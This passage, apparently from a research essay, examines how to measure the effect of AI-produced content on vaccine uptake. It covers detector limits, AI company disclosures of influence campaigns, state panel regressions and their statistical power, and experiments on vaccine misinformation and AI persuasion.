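Measuring the detector's sensitivity in every period is safer than measuring it only once. Researchers can generate posts with the models then in use, mix them with posts known to be written by humans, and run the detector on both. The test posts should resemble what people really publish, which is hard to achieve when propagandists don't share their prompts. Researchers should also record the detector's version and rescore the whole archive after each update, or the update will look like a change in exposure.

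A more elaborate model cannot solve the problem without new test data. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate a change in the detector's sensitivity from a change in the amount of AI text, so their estimates depend on what they assume beforehand. Their main model allows sensitivity to change once, after 2021, and then holds it constant. If newer language models have become steadily harder to detect, AI text has spread faster than the 8.1 percentage points a year they report since January 2025, and the narrow interval around their 24% estimate would not reflect this error.

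### Labels and watermarks

A label from the platform or the poster would make detection unnecessary. Some AI tools embed a hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, or attach a record of the file's origin under the C2PA standard. Instagram automatically labels images from certain AI editing tools. Such labels should produce few false alarms, but they miss content from tools that don't take part. Elmas notes that the origin record can also disappear when people share a file on social media.

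Gueorguieva and colleagues read 505 randomly chosen X posts by candidates that contained an image their detector had flagged. None of the posts had a disclosure from the candidate or a label from the platform. Some of the images were probably real, but it is very unlikely that all were. Most candidates may have had no duty to disclose, because nearly all the state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content.

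Spending records were no more useful. Of 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, 48% had no content flagged by the detectors, and most of the tools were for outreach or logistics. In a panel built on platform labels, the measured share of AI-produced content would also jump whenever a platform began to label another tool's output.

### What AI companies disclose

Unlike outsiders, AI companies can see what users ask their models to write. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, its first cases in the high-impact range.

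Much of what these campaigns published was not AI-produced. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's output appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they also used it to update their bosses.

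The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, which makes the articles hard to classify as human or AI-produced. They also used it to write the campaign's social media comments outright. A detector run on social media posts would have found these comments, but they were the least successful part of the campaign and attracted few likes, views or replies.

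Other cases vary in the same way. The operators in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) used ChatGPT to write posts in which they pretended to be Americans. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated posts and led to a fake think tank's website. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on that site were copies of other people's work.

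No company sees all the AI content that campaigns produce. The operators in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) made videos with other companies' tools, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with any company. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. A monthly count of disclosures would therefore reflect the companies' investigations as much as the campaigns. The disclosures would be more useful if companies also released lists of the posts, because researchers could then test detectors on real propaganda.

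### What public posts do not show

Most social media posts are too short for these text detectors. La Cava and colleagues tested only comments of at least 250 tokens (pieces of words), which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million. Gueorguieva and colleagues required at least 70 tokens. Visokay and colleagues required at least 500 characters and state that their results do not apply to social media platforms. Tweets in 2021 were limited to 280 characters, so a detector with a 500-character minimum could not have scored any tweet in the vaccine studies. If short and long posts differ in how often people use AI to write them, results from long posts will not apply to short ones.

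Researchers have to decide whether posts that people write with a model's help count as AI-produced, and these posts can also be hard to detect. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 English texts that people had written together with AI, in which the model had typically produced about three quarters of the words. Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%. Two teams using different detectors could therefore report very different levels of exposure for the same posts. Detectors may also have nothing to find when someone reads a chatbot's argument and repeats it in their own words.

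Private conversations with chatbots do not appear in public posts. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe receives a personal answer that may matter more to them than anything in their feed, and it may well encourage them to get vaccinated. If people in states with many AI-produced posts also consult chatbots more often, a regression on posts alone will mix the two effects, which may have opposite signs. Only the chatbot companies could measure this exposure by state, and they would have to do so without revealing what individuals had asked.

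## Whether a state panel could detect an effect of AI-produced content

If a platform released state-level view counts for every vaccine post, and researchers could reliably tell which posts a model had written, they could run a regression like those in the vaccine studies. But they could answer only some of the questions people ask about AI persuasion this way, and they would probably miss any effect that was not very large.

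### Three effects under one name

"The effect of AI persuasion" can mean at least three things. In an invented country without generative models, people post 100,000 false claims about vaccines, and every 1,000 claims prevent one vaccination. If the country had such models, people would write only 60,000 claims themselves, because some would use a model to write theirs. AI would produce another 80,000, which would be slightly more persuasive and prevent 1.2 vaccinations per 1,000.

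| Comparison | Calculation | Vaccinations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| AI-produced posts against no posts in their place | 80 × 1.2 | 96 |
| AI-produced posts against the same messages written by people | 80 × (1.2 − 1.0) | 16 |
| A world with cheap AI text against one without | 60 × 1.0 + 80 × 1.2 − 100 × 1.0 | 56 |

A platform considering whether to delete AI-produced posts needs the figure of 96. The figure of 16 measures how much persuasiveness propagandists gain by using a model instead of a person. The figure of 56 is more relevant to a government considering restrictions on the models, but it covers only posts. It leaves out the effects of chatbots that answer questions about vaccines, and cheap AI text may also make people doubt genuine reports.

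A state panel is best suited to comparing AI-produced posts with no posts. If AI-produced claims increase more in some states than in others while human-written claims stay the same, the regression can estimate the effect of the additional claims. It can also compare the average AI-produced post with the average human-written one, but these will differ in topic and audience as well as authorship. A panel contains no example of a world without cheap AI text, so it can only compare states where AI spread quickly with states where it spread slowly.

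### Two kinds of misinformation in one equation

To separate AI-produced misinformation from the rest, the panel equation needs a term for each:

uptake(s,t) = a(s) + d(t) + b₁ × AI(s,t) + b₂ × other(s,t) + error(s,t)

Here AI(s,t) is the number of AI-produced false claims that the average resident of state *s* saw in week *t*, and other(s,t) is the number of other false claims. The coefficient b₁ compares an AI-produced claim with no claim, and b₁ − b₂ compares it with a human-written one. Researchers can estimate this difference directly by entering the total number of claims in place of other(s,t), because

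b₁ × AI + b₂ × other = b₂ × total + (b₁ − b₂) × AI

Neither version of the equation can separate the effects of the two kinds of claims if the claims rise and fall together. The invented numbers below are what remains of each variable in one week after removing the state and time effects.

| State | AI-produced claims | Other claims | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| B | +2 | +4 | −4 |
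| C | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| D | −2 | −4 | +4 |

These data fit perfectly if b₁ is −2 and b₂ is zero, so that only AI-produced claims reduce vaccination. They fit just as well if b₁ is zero and b₂ is −1, or if b₁ is +2 and b₂ is −2, in which case AI-produced claims increase vaccination. The data show only that one AI-produced claim and two other claims together are associated with two fewer doses.

Real data are rarely this bad, but the standard error of b₁ grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where *r* is the correlation between the two exposures after removing the fixed effects. That factor is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. High correlations are likely, since the same news story can prompt both kinds of posts and the same people may share both. In the 2021 Twitter data, 6,839 of the 10,925 users whom Lyu and colleagues linked to fake news had also shared links to traditional outlets.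 People who share such different sources are unlikely to avoid AI-written posts entirely or to share only those.

Detector errors also make the separation harder. Suppose AI-produced claims have no effect, each human-written claim reduces vaccination by one dose, and the detector misses 30% of AI-produced claims but never flags a human-written one. Of ten AI-produced claims, it counts three as human-written, so the equation predicts a loss of three doses that never happens. A coefficient of +0.43 on flagged claims offsets that loss across the seven that were detected, and AI-produced misinformation would therefore seem to increase vaccination.

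### Which states see more AI-produced content?

New models usually become available in every state on the same day. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports sharp increases in AI use after major product launches. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. If that rise had reduced vaccination by the same amount in every state, a panel regression with time effects would not detect the reduction.

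A panel therefore depends on differences between states. No source measures exposure to AI-produced posts by state, but several measure AI use. The most detailed, *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses Microsoft's records, mostly from desktops and laptops, to estimate the share of working-age residents in every state and county who use AI. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) gives a national share of 31.3%, with Maryland highest at 36.3%, followed by Utah (35.7%) and Texas (35.3%). West Virginia, Maine, Montana, Mississippi and Vermont are among the lowest. The gap is wider between metropolitan counties (32.9%) and rural ones (16.2%), according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026).

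Other measures rank the states differently. *美國企業AI導入速度不同調 各州使用率差異顯著* (方, 2026) summarises Census Bureau data on AI use by businesses in the first half of 2026. Arizona has the highest rate, at 24.4%, Texas is close to the national baseline of 18.9%, at 20.8%, and West Virginia has the lowest, at 13.5%. For Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found the highest use per working-age resident in Washington, D.C., Utah and California. A researcher's choice of measure would therefore determine which states count as highly exposed.

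AI use also varies with income, education and age, all of which can affect vaccination. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 40.2% of households with incomes under $25,000 had used AI in a two-month period, compared with 76.7% of those with $150,000 or more. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 and 23% of those aged 65 and over had ever used a chatbot. The 2025 Anthropic report found that states with 1% higher income per head had 1.8% more Claude use. Income explained less than half of the variation between states, and Anthropic later found that the mix of occupations also plays a key role.

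Controlling for such characteristics could remove much of the variation in exposure. Misra and colleagues left out each state in turn and predicted AI use in its large counties from age structure and urbanicity, using relationships learned from the other states. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates, so these characteristics account for about 77% of the variance. Part of this fit is built in, because the full model uses the same characteristics. If controls removed 77% of the variance in exposure, the standard error would roughly double.

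Using AI also differs from seeing AI-produced posts. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may scroll past generated images every day. The US county with the highest AI use is Williamsburg, Virginia, a college town where Fortune (2026) puts it at 73.7%. Many of those users are presumably students, few of whom have children to vaccinate.

A regression with state fixed effects needs exposure to change at different rates across states, as use of Claude has. Anthropic (2026) reports that the top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026, as states with less use caught up. This variation is useful, but the states catching up also tend to be poorer, and vaccination there may be following a different trend for other reasons. The variation may also not last. Anthropic calculates that, at this rate, use per person will be roughly equal across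 states in five to nine years.

### Vaccine policy changed at the same time

Much else changed in American vaccination during the years when AI spread, including how it was recorded. Lin and Mirsattari's state panel has no measles vaccination data for 2022 and uses a new source from 2023 onwards. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the break in the data almost coincides with the arrival of popular chatbots. Coverage seems to recover after the break, but Lin and Mirsattari warn that the new reporting method may explain part of that. Time effects would remove the problem only if the change of source shifted every state's figures equally.

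In 2025, a measles outbreak in West Texas infected more than 700 people, and another began in South Carolina that autumn and continued into 2026. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025, and in January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for every child. States responded differently to these national decisions. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii began issuing joint recommendations, while Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end school vaccine requirements. West Virginia's governor had already ordered the state to accept religious exemptions in January 2025, which led to a long legal dispute.

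The outbreak in Texas and the easier exemptions in West Virginia could bias the coefficient in either direction. An outbreak frightens some parents into vaccinating their children, and Texas is near the top of Microsoft's ranking of AI use. Easier exemptions probably lower vaccination, and West Virginia is near the bottom. In a comparison of levels, both events would make AI use appear to raise vaccination. But if West Virginia's AI use is now growing faster than other states', a regression with state fixed effects would attribute the exemptions' effect to AI.

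Controlling for exemption rules would help with this, but it could also hide part of the effect. If AI-produced campaigns had helped persuade legislators to relax the rules, the estimate would leave out any effect that came through that change. Lin and Mirsattari left exemption policy out of their regression for a similar reason, since politics shapes it.

### How large would an effect have to be?

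The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest true effect that a study would detect in 80% of cases, by convention, with a test at the 5% level. An estimate is significant at that level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that threshold, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors.

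Lyu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.59 for fake news, so the smallest effect their panel could reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.59 = 1.65. If they entered the shares of users as fractions, as seems likely, a one-point increase in the percentage of users sharing fake news would have to prevent 0.0165 first doses per hundred residents a day to be detected. In a country of 330 million, that is about 54,500 first doses a day.

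If the share of users who linked to fake-news sites was close to the share of tweets that did, 0.7%, then all the fake-news sharing amounted to less than one percentage point. The regression would have reliably detected an effect only if all of this sharing together had prevented about 38,000 first doses a day, or 2.8 million over the 73 days of the study. That is 2.3% of all first doses, at a rate of 0.5 first doses per hundred residents a day.

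*Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* estimates about 14,000 refusals in six months. That is roughly 75 a day, one five-hundredth of the smallest effect the state regression could have detected. The estimate seems to leave out most of the later losses. The figure that includes them, 840,000, is about 4,500 a day over the 185 days from 6 February to 9 August, still about an eighth of the smallest detectable effect.

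The two coefficients are in different units, so only the totals can be compared. One coefficient is expressed per unit of the share of users who post fake-news links. The other is a loss of 0.00032 vaccinations per resident for each antivaccine tweet per resident, weighted by retweets. A given share of users can post any number of tweets, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. The totals also cover different content, because antivaccine tweets are a much larger category than links to fake-news sites.

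A study this imprecise can also mislead when its result is statistically significant. Suppose the true loss is 4,500 doses a day. The standard error of the total is about 13,600, so the study would get a significant result only about 6% of the time. Any significant estimate would be at least 26,700 doses a day in either direction, about six times the true loss, and nearly one in five of these estimates would have the wrong sign.

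All these calculations assume that the standard error of 0.59 is correct. If lasting differences between states make the true standard error twice as large, the smallest detectable effect in each calculation also doubles.

### When AI produces a tenth of the content

Suppose that AI produces a tenth of the false claims, close to the 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites where Visokay and colleagues found AI text. If the sharing of AI-produced claims also varies a tenth as much between states, the standard error of its coefficient is ten times as large, or 5.9. For the panel to detect an effect, one more percentage point of users sharing such claims would have to prevent 545,000 first doses a day.

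Only 0.07% of users would be sharing AI-produced posts, so the total effect needed for detection is again about 38,000 doses a day. These posts, a tenth of the total, would have to do as much harm as the smallest amount the regression could have detected from all posts. If the correlation between AI-produced and other claims is 0.9, the effect needed rises to about 88,000 doses a day, or more than 5% of all first doses. If AI-produced posts are no more persuasive than the rest, they cause only a tenth of the harm. Detecting that would take a standard error a tenth as large for the total effect, and therefore about 100 times as much independent data.

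The tenfold increase in the standard error may be an overestimate. Lyu and colleagues identified about 15 times as many users who shared traditional news as users who shared fake news, yet the standard error for fake news was only 2.2 times as large. Rare content can vary more in proportion to its average than common content does. But with so few tweets, some of that extra variation is probably due to chance, and chance variation shrinks the coefficient towards zero as well as reducing the standard error.

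### More counties, more years or better exposure data

Using the roughly 3,100 US counties instead of the 50 states would make the standard error almost eight times smaller if counties were independent and researchers could measure exposure equally well in all of them. But counties in the same state share news, politics and health policy. With about 62 counties per state and a within-state correlation of 0.3 in both exposure and errors, the variance is 1 + 61 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 6.5, times as large as with independent counties. The 3,100 counties then provide about as much information as 480 independent ones, and the standard error is only about three times smaller than with 50 states.

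Exposure data would also become very sparse, since the 26,998 fake-news tweets average fewer than nine per county over 73 days. Vaccination data can be a problem too. Lin and Mirsattari had usable county data for only four states, and coverage in the Texas counties was so uniformly close to 97% that there was little variation to explain.

Their county regression covered 410 counties and included state fixed effects. The standard error for Republican vote share was 3.31, so the minimum detectable effect was 9.3, or 0.93 percentage points of measles coverage for every ten points of vote share. That is not much less than the 1.09 points they found between states. Even with hundreds of counties, the regression could only just have detected a relation as strong as the one with party politics, and the effect of AI-produced posts is probably weaker.

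Extending the study period helps if a state's exposure and uptake vary independently from week to week. But a 73-day study would have to run for 20 years to make the standard error ten times smaller. AI models would change so much in that time that the coefficient would average the effects of very different technologies. A study of routine childhood vaccination would take even longer, because the state panel has only one figure a year for it.

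Better exposure data would improve the study's credibility more than its precision. If only a third of the variance in measured exposure is real, the true loss must be about 114,000 doses a day, not 38,000, for the regression to detect it reliably. Perfect exposure data would lower this threshold to about 66,000. The gain is less than threefold because removing the noise also reduces the variation in exposure, which increases the standard error. With perfect data for every county, the threshold would be about 21,000 a day, still nearly five times the larger estimate for antivaccine tweets. Actual view counts would also solve the problem of a few posters having many readers, which more sharing data cannot fix.

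### The case for running it anyway

The best reason to run such a panel is that it costs little and could detect a very large effect. At X's reported price of half a cent per post, 250,000 posts a month would cost about $1,250. If researchers could match between a tenth and a fifth of them to a state, as the teams working with 2021 tweets did, they would have an average of 500 to 1,000 posts per state each month. Vaccination records already exist, and once the code works, adding each new month takes little effort.

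Small experiments and expert intuition could both miss a large effect. A coordinated campaign might reach millions of people with personalised messages, or a false story might spread from person to person far beyond those who saw the original post. If either reduced vaccination by 10% in the most exposed states, a state panel might well detect it, and health departments would want to know quickly. A null result would also be useful if researchers had measured exposure well, because the confidence interval would give an upper bound on the harm.

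If AI-produced content has no effect, independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Testing each month at the 0.4% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to 3.7 standard errors. This increase is acceptable for a system meant to find only large effects. Researchers should fix the threshold, the detector and the controls in advance, and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate the states behind it, since a storm or a new exemption rule could have caused it.

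## Experiments and natural experiments that measure behaviour

A state's exposure to false claims partly reflects what its residents already believed, and a panel regression can only try to correct for this. Experiments and natural experiments avoid the problem by using differences in exposure that do not come from the audience. In an experiment, researchers create the difference, usually by random assignment. In a natural experiment, they use one that arose for other reasons, such as a court ruling or the order of channels on cable television.

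### Which parents had most reason to worry?

In 2007 American television began giving far more time to the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Parents were pressing the claim in a federal vaccine court, and the actress Jenny McCarthy repeated it on talk shows. *The Impact of Vaccine Misinformation* (Tangvatcharapong, 2024), a Hitotsubashi University working paper, counts the stories on six networks that reported the claim without refuting it. The count averaged 7.5 a year from 2001 to 2006, then rose to 33 in 2007 and 79.5 in 2008.

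Almost every American home had a television, so no group of parents escaped the coverage. Tangvatcharapong therefore compares the parents likely to be most sensitive to the claim with those likely to be least sensitive. The most sensitive group has firstborn sons and mothers over 30, because autism is more common in boys and in children of older parents, and because first-time parents have had less time to form an opinion. The least sensitive group has later-born daughters and mothers under 30. The method, **difference-in-differences**, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

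effect = (sensitive after − sensitive before) − (other after − other before)

If coverage fell from 94% to 91% in the sensitive group and rose from 90% to 91% in the other, the effect would be −3 − 1, or −4 percentage points.

The data come from the National Immunization Survey for 2002 to 2019 and cover only the roughly 70% of children whose healthcare providers supplied vaccination records. The surge in coverage lowered MMR vaccination in the sensitive group by 3.3 percentage points at 15 months of age and by 4.1 points at 29 months, so at least some parents skipped the vaccine or delayed it by more than a few weeks. After 2012 the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. These figures probably understate the harm, because the comparison group saw the same programmes.

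The design assumes that without the coverage, vaccination would have changed equally in both groups. Before 2007 it did change similarly in the two groups. But a recession soon followed the surge in coverage, and it may have affected younger and older mothers differently. When Tangvatcharapong lets the effect of income, education and other characteristics vary from year to year, the estimate at 29 months stays at −4.1, which is reassuring. Chickenpox vaccine, which children get at the same age as MMR, shows a similar fall of 4.4 points. This result is less reassuring, because chickenpox vaccination in the two groups had already begun to diverge before the coverage surged.

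The p-values of 0.012 and 0.003 also overstate the strength of the evidence. Tangvatcharapong obtained them by randomly reassigning sex, birth order and mother's age among the children in each year and estimating the effect again, 10,000 times. This accounts for chance differences between individual children, but not for an event that affects all older first-time mothers for several years. With only two groups, one such event could produce the whole result.

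### A court ruling and the spread of broadband

In March 2012 a court in Rimini awarded compensation to an Italian family after concluding that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. Google searches in Italy for vaccines and autism rose about 600%. Carrieri, Madio and Principe (2019), in *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news*, reasoned that the ruling would do more damage where more households could get broadband. Broadband access depended largely on the terrain and the condition of old telephone lines, which have little to do with opinions about vaccines.

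The study used data on 21 Italian regions from 2006 to 2016. After the ruling, a ten-percentage-point increase in broadband coverage was associated with an MMR vaccination rate 1.44 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.55. Vaccination rates for polio, diphtheria and hepatitis B fell by similar amounts, but these three results are not independent of one another, because Italian children often get all three vaccines in a single injection.

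The weak point is how the regression handles time. To save coefficients, Carrieri and colleagues used a straight national trend and a single shift in 2012 instead of year effects, which would have required eight more coefficients. Broadband coverage in Italy rose from 15% to 76% over the period, or about six points a year. Suppose it had risen at the same rate in every region, and vaccination had begun to fall by one point a year everywhere after 2012 for some unrelated reason. A straight trend cannot change slope in 2012, so the regression would attribute the fall to broadband and give a coefficient of −1/6.1, or −0.16 per point, close to the published −0.144. In the real data, vaccination fell more sharply after the ruling in regions with more broadband, so the effect may well exist, but year effects would show how much of the estimate depends on that difference between regions.

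*Vax Populi* (Giaccherini, Kopinska and Rovigatti, 2022), a later Italian study, comes closer to the American Twitter panels. It classified Italian tweets about vaccines from 2013 to 2018 and matched them to vaccination records by municipality. To isolate the effect of what users saw, it used only the part of each user's stance that could be predicted from tweets by friends of friends, meaning accounts that the user's contacts followed but the user did not. A ten-point rise in anti-vaccine stance lowered MMR coverage by 0.43 points and led to 2.1 more hospitalisations per 100,000 residents.

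This works only if friends of friends affect a user's opinion without sharing its causes. That is doubtful because people choose like-minded friends, who do the same. The team also measured each user's network at the end of the period, when a user who had turned against vaccines could already have joined different circles. Giaccherini and colleagues found no effect on the combined injection, but Carrieri and colleagues had found one on several of its components. The studies cover different periods, but their disagreement is another reason to want year effects in the earlier one.

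### Fox News and its place in the channel list

Casual viewers who flick through channels stop more often at low numbers. Cable companies gave Fox News a low number in some places and a high one in others, so its position can serve as an **instrument**: something that changes exposure but affects the outcome in no other way. In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of viewing = effect of position on vaccination / effect of position on viewing

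*Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Pinna, Picard and Goessmann, 2022) applied this to about 2,750 US counties. In May and June 2021, an extra weekly hour of Fox News viewing by the average household reduced completed vaccinations by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 people per week. The effect appeared only among people under 65 and faded by the end of June.

The effect is in a plausible direction but implausibly large. A difference of one standard deviation in viewing, about four hours a week, would mean 1.5 to 3.2 fewer vaccinations per 100 people per week. Diesel and colleagues found that between 1.9% and 3.6% of adults under 30 started vaccination each week in the same spring. The two figures cover different doses and ages, but an effect nearly as large as the whole weekly rate suggests that the estimate is inflated.

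Dividing by a small number may have distorted the estimate. If a better channel position raises viewing by only a tenth of a standard deviation, any other influence of position on vaccination is multiplied by ten in the final estimate. The first-stage F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 13.85 for Fox News, a little above the common threshold of 10. It is only 4.45 for MSNBC and 2.53 for CNN, so the lack of a significant effect for those networks is weak evidence that they had none.

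Channel position could also affect vaccination in other ways, since a channel keeps its place for years. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Fox News on health behavior during COVID-19*, used the same instrument and found that Fox News had already reduced social distancing in early 2020. People in places where the network had a low channel number may therefore have held different views of the disease by the start of 2021, regardless of what it then broadcast about vaccines. Pinna and colleagues found no effect on flu vaccination in earlier years and take this as evidence against a general distrust of vaccines. But their estimate for 2016 is −0.58 with a standard error of 7.46, which is compatible with a change of 14 points in either direction.

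### A change in Twitter's rules

When a platform suddenly starts removing false claims, exposure also changes for reasons outside any one user's control. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and from March 2021 it suspended accounts for repeated violations under a "five strikes" policy. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) followed 25 communities of users through more than 400 million tweets. They used earlier data to forecast how each community would have behaved without the new rules, and compared the forecasts with the communities' actual behaviour. They then compared the changes in vaccine-sceptical communities with those in corresponding pro-vaccination communities.

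The best-known American sceptics posted a smaller share of the tweets under the five-strikes policy, but others more than made up for it. Sceptical communities' share of vaccine tweets rose from roughly 25% before the rules to 60% by the end of 2022, and their tweets went from about one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200.

Broniatowski and colleagues avoid causal language because the vaccine rollout and the attack on the US Capitol came at almost the same time and may have affected the communities differently. The study also measures only what happened on Twitter. Estimating an effect on vaccination would require the rules to reduce exposure by more in some places than in others. The rules applied everywhere at once, and sceptical content grew, so they are a poor natural experiment for vaccination. A rule that a platform introduced region by region, in random order, would be a much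 better one.

### Trump's endorsement in randomly chosen counties

Randomisation removes most of these doubts, but the estimates can still be imprecise. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Larsen, Ryan and colleagues bought YouTube advertising in October 2021 in 1,014 counties chosen at random from areas with low vaccination. The 27-second advertisement showed Donald Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine on Fox News. It ran 11.6 million times, reached six million people and cost just under $100,000.

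By CDC records, the campaign added 102.6 first doses in the average treated county, with a standard error of 78.74. The total across all treated counties was 104,036 doses, or about one per dollar spent. The one-tailed p-value is 0.097, and the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 52,000 fewer doses to 261,000 more. When the team analysed vaccination rates and weighted counties by population, the result was no longer significant at the 10% level.

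The central estimate implies that the advertisement led one viewer in 58 to get vaccinated, which seems too many given that only 12% of viewings lasted to the end. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 220 doses per county (one viewer in 27) or more. As in an imprecise panel, chance has probably exaggerated the estimate, and the true number of doses is likely to be well below 104,000.

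The trial also does not show that Trump was the reason for any effect. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that another good advertisement might have worked as well. Their estimated effect was larger in counties where Trump's support was below the sample median of 69.4%. In the survey experiments in *Endorsements vs. information*, partisan endorsers often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarised respondents. The two results may be compatible because the audiences differed. YouTube's system placed the advertisement on the Fox News channel more often than on any other, so its audience was probably more Republican than average, whereas the surveys included people from across the political spectrum.

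### AI conversations and real petitions

Experiments with AI have produced much clearer results, but for acts that take less effort than a vaccination. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), British adults talked for about seven minutes to a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The team told the model to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons or the treatment of pigs. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on the petition site. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

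Conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, which used prompts designed to get people to act. Participants in the first experiment also gave the sponsoring organisation eight pence more of their bonus payment.

The models and prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment (interval about −0.5 to 0.5) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second (about −0.6 to 0.8). The intervals are wide because there are so few data points, so a moderate correlation remains possible. A direct comparison of prompts is stronger evidence. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get a signature (16.2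 points, against 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies).

This is partly because the model changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the people it mobilised to sign were mainly existing supporters. Researchers who measure only beliefs when they test vaccine messages could therefore choose the wrong message, or conclude that a message is harmless because it changes few minds.

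Anti-vaccine persuasion also differs from a petition drive in that it succeeds when people do nothing. None of these experiments tests this difference. If inaction is easier to bring about than action, effects on signatures understate the danger.

### Against professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. The canvassers and the model each held typed conversations with participants, who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

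The canvassers had to work by typing, which may explain part of the gap. In a separate test on political opinions, the team slowed the model to human speed and limited its messages to about 50 words, down from almost 300, and its lead over champion debaters disappeared. The unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

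About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the experiments on political opinions, the model's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over a median of ten months.

### A chatbot for parents in China

At least one trial of a language model has checked vaccination records. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui province. The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine prevents most cervical cancer, but families in these areas had to pay for it, and the version they preferred was scarce. The team randomised 180 school classes. For two weeks, half the parents could use a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database of official health information. The others received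 only the usual local promotion.

| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | Official records |
| Appointment booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) | Parents' answers |
| Either | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) | Both |

The headline difference of 5.3 points therefore comes mostly from unverified bookings, which parents who had just used the researchers' chatbot may have been more inclined to report. Recorded vaccinations differed by 1.2 points, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.9 before accounting for similarities within classes. That is still a large effect for two weeks, and waits of half a year or more for the preferred vaccine would have kept many willing families out of the records.

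Two features of the trial make it hard to credit the chatbot alone. Coordinators sent the chatbot group a reminder every four days but sent the other parents none, and a reminder by itself can prompt a booking. About 19% of parents in each group were also missing from the analysis, although the team call it intention-to-treat, which would normally include everyone. A comparison with parents who got the same reminders and a link to an ordinary leaflet would show what the chatbot added.

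As with the petitions, behaviour changed without a matching change in attitudes. Parents' willingness to vaccinate and their confidence in the vaccine changed similarly in both groups. During the trial, 49% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional, against 18% of the other group. About three quarters of parents were willing to vaccinate at the start, and the chatbot seems to have helped willing parents act on their intentions.

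### From a paid conversation to a feed

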